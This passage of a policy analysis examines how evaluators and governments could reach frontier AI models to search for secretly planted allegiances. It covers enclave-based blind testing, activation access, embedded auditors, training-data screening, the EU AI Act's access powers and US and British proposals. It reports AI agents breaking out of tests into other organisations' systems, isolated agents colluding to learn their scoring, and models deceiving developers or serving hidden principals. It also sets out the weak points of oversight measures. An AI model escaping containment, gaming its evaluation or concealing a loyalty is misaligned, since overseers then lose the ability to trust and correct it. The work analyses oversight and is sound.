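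Google DeepMind announced a trial using real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* by Isaac, Messing and Lum. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own confidential prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both evaluators could only send prompts and receive answers, so they still had black-box access despite the cryptography.

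The evaluators also had to trust Google in several ways. Trask and colleagues had planned to restrict any code that the evaluator couldn't read to a list of approved functions that can't send data out. Rebuilding Gemini's software to fit that rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted some uninspected code. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild all of the software to check its fingerprints. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user, but that is less reassuring here because the trial ran on Google's cloud and Google owns the model under test. These compromises are reasonable for a benchmark of harmful content, but they would be much harder to accept if the evaluator suspected someone senior at Google.

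Enclaves can also have ordinary security flaws. Meta uses them to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages, with the same kinds of AMD and Nvidia technology as the 2024 trial. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in that system, eight of them serious enough to let attackers bypass its privacy protections. The audit led to fixes, but a developer could fairly ask for a similar audit before putting its most valuable weights into an enclave.

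CAISI's March 2026 agreement with OpenMined is for research on this kind of testing. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. One use it mentions is measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity. The announcement names no frontier developer and gives no results. The agreement shows that CAISI is interested in the method, but not that anyone has given it a closed model to test this way.

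### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave in which an auditor can do more than prompt the model. The auditor can also record activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to the input, while a filter checks everything that leaves the enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of the idea on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The software that recorded the activations came from UK AISI, which evidently has a tool ready for such work if a developer agrees to it.

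The encryption made these runs 33 to 38 per cent slower, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model in an enclave. To produce one token, the main processor normally uses a single instruction to trigger a stored sequence of hundreds of operations on the graphics chip. The recording software has to copy out activations between layers, which a stored sequence doesn't allow, so the processor sends every instruction separately. This creates hundreds of times more messages between the two chips, and an enclave has to encrypt each one.

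That percentage leaves out most of the slowdown. In one set of timings, an ordinary run without encryption took 0.445 seconds. Recording activations raised this to 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption raised it to 2.168, almost five times the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better software to remove some of the delay by slowing down only the layers under study. Even if runs took five times as long, a government could feasibly examine thousands of conversations, though not the millions that blind querying would take.

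The test shows that white-box work in an enclave is feasible for a very large model. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test leaves open whether a developer would agree to this for weights it wanted to keep secret.

An enclave also can't prove that the model inside it is the one customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed test results in a public registry, so that users can check whether the system they are using is the one that passed. For that check to work, the developer would have to produce similar proof for its everyday service. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. It adds that developers have their own reason to want this, since it would help them detect insider tampering. A government searching a model for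 an allegiance would need such proof whichever of the five arrangements it used.

### Evaluators inside the company

The simplest way for evaluators to study weights without removing them is to work in the developer's building. There, they could in principle do anything an employee can, including training copies of the model and comparing checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues describe how other industries handle visits from outside auditors, with screened staff, escorts, dedicated review rooms and a ban on wireless connections from the visitors' own devices. On-site access needs no new cryptography, but evaluators depend on the developer's staff to give them the right model and a machine that hasn't been altered.

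Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes work, including the study of activations. They give no examples, and they add that those who get copies of frontier weights tend to have close relationships with the developer, such as being its employees. This may reconcile their account with that of Charnock and colleagues, who found no public case of white-box access for outside evaluators.

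METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has had unusual access to OpenAI. In one earlier evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings, as Charnock and colleagues report. Such a statement takes the company almost no effort and reveals no secrets, but evaluators have to trust the person who makes it.

In August 2026, METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face the month before. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that they seemed mainly to want to understand how they would be scored. If a model were caught helping a hidden principal, investigators would need to do a similar investigation, because records of the model's work and reasoning could show whom it meant to benefit. But evaluators searching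 for a hidden allegiance would not have a known incident to start from, as METR did.

Embedding evaluators permanently in a company could go further. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop over months, ask engineers why they made a change and notice when somebody bypassed the usual approvals. This is a better way to look for an allegiance than testing the finished model, because someone has to plant the allegiance and may leave traces in the company's records.

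How useful the pledges are for a search depends on their terms. Evaluators who are only allowed to observe safety tests would learn little about who altered a dataset. Those who need a manager's permission to open a file can't easily investigate that manager. The pledges also concern third parties, so a government would benefit only if its own staff could take part or if the evaluators were free to report to it.

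### Sight of the training data

None of the enclave trials gave an evaluator access to a developer's training data, although screening the data was the only method that found Lamerton and Roger's planted examples without a hint. Charnock and colleagues include "controlled querying of datasets" in their highest level of disclosure. The data would stay on the developer's servers, where the evaluator could run searches, perhaps with a daily limit on how many passages it could read in full. The evaluator could also run a classifier over all the data and read only the passages the classifier flagged. Running these searches in an enclave could hide them from the developer.

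The evaluator would still need to know that nobody had deleted the planted examples before the search began. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a fact about data without revealing the data. But they think these tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at this scale.

A cheaper precaution is to store a hash of each batch of data when training uses it. If anyone later deleted or changed the data, the hash would no longer match. Someone other than the party suspected of tampering has to collect the hashes during training and keep them. Embedded evaluators could do that, but a team that arrives after training would have to take the developer's word for what data the model was trained on.

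## Legal powers to demand access

Developers can refuse any of these arrangements in the United States and Britain, where government testing is voluntary, but they can't lawfully refuse a formal demand for access in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, and to fine those that deny it access.

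### Article 92 of the AI Act

The European Commission's page *Article 92* gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, if the documents and answers supplied under Article 91 aren't enough. It may also evaluate the most capable models, and only those, to investigate "systemic risks at Union level". An alert from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation, but the wording doesn't require an alert. In both cases the office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

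The Commission may then ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights or activations, so a developer could have argued that an API login was enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes that argument much harder. It says the Commission may demand "internal access", source code, weights, access to the model's hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. The last item seems to cover reading and altering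 activations, though the regulation doesn't use the word. The access can include, but isn't limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Developers mustn't impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

For the model itself, this covers everything in AL3, the highest of Charnock and colleagues' levels, plus the weights. Whether it covers training data is less certain, because the regulation doesn't name it. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes the data because some employees can read it. A developer could reply that the law covers access to a model and its elements, and that a dataset is neither. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but this is too coarse to reveal a few hundred planted conversations.

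The regulation also lets the Commission keep its tests on a developer's servers partly secret, by ordering the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. However, the developer's staff would have to do this, and the Commission would need some way to check that they had.

The Commission's duty to state a purpose and reasons makes this secrecy harder to keep. If the Commission wrote that it suspected the model of being loyal to the company's chief executive, it would warn the chief executive. It could instead describe the purpose broadly, as an investigation of hidden behaviour, or demand a copy of the weights and run its tests on its own machines.

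The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with the developer being evaluated or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people who know how to study a frontier model's internals work for developers or have contracts with them. Developers can object that an expert isn't independent enough, so they will presumably learn who is examining their model.

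### Whether a hidden allegiance is a systemic risk

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions implanted allegiances, so a search for them would have to fit one of the two grounds. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to such things as public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A widely used model that secretly served a foreign government could easily have such an effect. A developer might object that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty in a model with only 1.5 billion weights. The Commission could answer that the same loyalty is far more dangerous in a model that can run a cyberattack or advise a minister. The Commission's argument seems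 stronger, but no court has ruled on the question.

The Commission could also use the compliance ground. Developers of the most capable models must test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyber threats. The Commission could ask what a developer does to stop an insider from tampering with training, and evaluate the model if the answer is inadequate.

The Commission would then have to justify the depth of access, because the regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A developer could cite AuditBench, in which an auditing agent did little better with white-box tools than with plain chat. The Commission could cite Lamerton and Roger's audits, in which prompts revealed nothing unless the auditor knew whom the model served. Without a method that reliably finds loyalties, it is hard to prove either that a search needs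 the weights or that prompts are enough.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves most testing to developers and the outside evaluators they choose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

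Under the Code, external evaluators get "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define, for 20 business days in most cases. These terms are much weaker than the Commission's own powers. A developer could offer the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels for 20 business days and reasonably argue that it had complied.

The Code requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a chatbot nudged officials towards its principal's interests, that might count as harmful manipulation. But evaluators would normally test for manipulation by measuring how well a model persuades people, and a model with a secret loyalty could score poorly on that measure.

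*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible. A developer that had never looked for hidden loyalties might then have to say so, which would give the AI Office a reason to ask why.

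### What the Commission has done with its powers

So far the Commission appears to have asked questions but not demanded access to a model. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as the 29th, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as the 24th. Some requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training content.

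The requests on external evaluation could produce an official record of how much access outside testers have had. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission hasn't published the replies.

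The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said that first actions "are always requests for information" and that investigations could follow. If the companies' answers are insufficient again, the Commission will have met the condition for an evaluation on the compliance ground.

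The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. ENISA isn't part of the AI Office, and nothing in the article's summary suggests that ENISA used Article 92. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the developers, according to Martino Lena.

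Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules won't apply during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

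On either view, the Commission probably can't demand access to a well-behaved model before its release. This is a serious handicap for a capability test, but it has one advantage for a search, because the Commission could insist on examining the version customers actually use. If it found something alarming and had preliminary evidence of a breach of the Act, it could order urgent interim measures, including keeping the model off the market.

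### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. Several bills would create compulsory access, and the three below show how much they differ.

| Bill | Who would get access | What developers would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Department of Energy | code, training data, weights and details of training, on request |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | National Security Agency | access at least 21 days before release, reportedly including weights |
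| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | licensed private auditors | "sufficient access to company materials", in a June 2026 draft |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever materials the programme needs. A developer that refused couldn't deploy the system and would have to pay at least $1 million for each day it was in violation. The deployment ban would probably matter more to a large developer than the minimum fine, which comes to $365 million a year.

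This is the only one of the three bills known to give access to the training data as well as the weights. The department could screen the data for planted examples, train its own copies of the model and test them without the developer watching. It could use nearly all the methods suggested by the experiments with planted models.

The bill's stated purpose fits a search for hidden loyalties less well. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and scheming. Loss of control includes pursuing goals that the designers or operators didn't intend. Scheming means deceiving "human designers or operators", for example by hiding the system's true objectives. If a foreign agency secretly poisoned a developer's data, the resulting loyalty would meet both definitions, because the developer would be one of the victims.

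But if the chief executive had ordered the loyalty, the model would be pursuing the goal its designers intended. It would be deceiving customers, but they may not count as "operators", a term the bill leaves undefined. The programme also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, so officials might justify a search on that ground. Still, the bill's clearest language does not cover loyalties planted by company leaders, who are among the people most likely to plant one.

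The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026). The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license private organisations to audit developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft would have auditors check whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, then report to CAISI. The term "company materials" might cover only documents. An auditor could reasonably call a framework inadequate if it ignored insider tampering, but that is much weaker than a right to read a model's activations. The bill has been with House committees since 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

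Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make pre-release access compulsory, whereas Executive Order 14409 leaves it to the developer. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the American law firm King & Spalding, describes a duty to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 calendar days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) also lists access to the weights and to information about how the model runs, and fines of at least $100,000 a day. The 21 days include about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 in the EU's Code, but an agency that kept the weights could continue evaluating the model after release.

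Text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would cover models based on how well they perform, or could be modified to perform, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A weaker model wouldn't be covered even if it had a hidden allegiance. The agency could check a covered model for foreign tampering and might have intelligence about where to start. Like the Department of Energy, the agency is part of the executive branch, so the Foundation for American Innovation's argument for an evaluator outside the executive applies to both bills.

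Other proposals are less specific about access. A contents list from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office shows that her draft includes an evaluation programme with a duty to participate, under section headings that closely match those in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. MeriTalk reports that the draft would also let federal agencies buy only models that meet standards including "ideological neutrality". An agency could check for an obvious slant with prompts alone, but a model with a narrow loyalty would pass.

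Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework would require developers to give testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That could include any level of access. The framework is a set of principles and not yet a bill.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. A judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.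 A model that quietly favoured its developer's leaders would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House wouldn't act before a recess lasting until after the November elections (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senators were also discussing a narrower power that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A developer could presumably answer such a request with documents.

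### The White House Accord and the Illinois audits

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump, who signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called it "morally binding", but it cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Press accounts of its terms do not mention any right for a government body to test models.

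An external auditor might still help guard against insiders. If the auditor could ask who can alter a training run and who approves changes, it would be harder for one executive to secretly train a loyalty into the model. But the auditor will see only what each company agrees to show, and a company whose leaders had something to hide would presumably agree to little.

Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, which the accord has no power to do, but requiring a company to undergo an audit doesn't necessarily require it to give auditors access to its model. An auditor checking whether a company followed its safety procedures can do much of the work with records and interviews. Such an audit would cover implanted allegiances only if the procedures did, for example by promising to protect training data from tampering. A federal law could also override state requirements, and Anthropic's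 draft would override some of them.

### The British debate

Britain is still debating whether to legislate. Narayan, the AI minister, is wary of a legal duty, while the Ada Lovelace Institute objects to relying on voluntary cooperation. Both sides can cite what happened in the autumn, when a White House request was enough to interrupt the AI Security Institute's access, but ministers restored it without a statute. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, both broke into a simulated company network in every run that finished, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

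A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It would be of limited use in a dispute with the US government, because a developer could obey both governments by delaying the British release until American agencies had finished. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by not selling there. The law would be more useful for getting deeper access to models already on sale in Britain, because the developer would lose customers by withdrawing them.

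Parliament would also have to decide what the testing is for. A law that only made the institute's documented arrangements binding wouldn't secure access to activations, weights or training data. To support a search for hidden loyalties, the law would need to name them as a purpose of testing and include those planted by a developer's own leaders. It would also need to let testers keep their suspicions from the company, as the EU's logging clause is meant to do.
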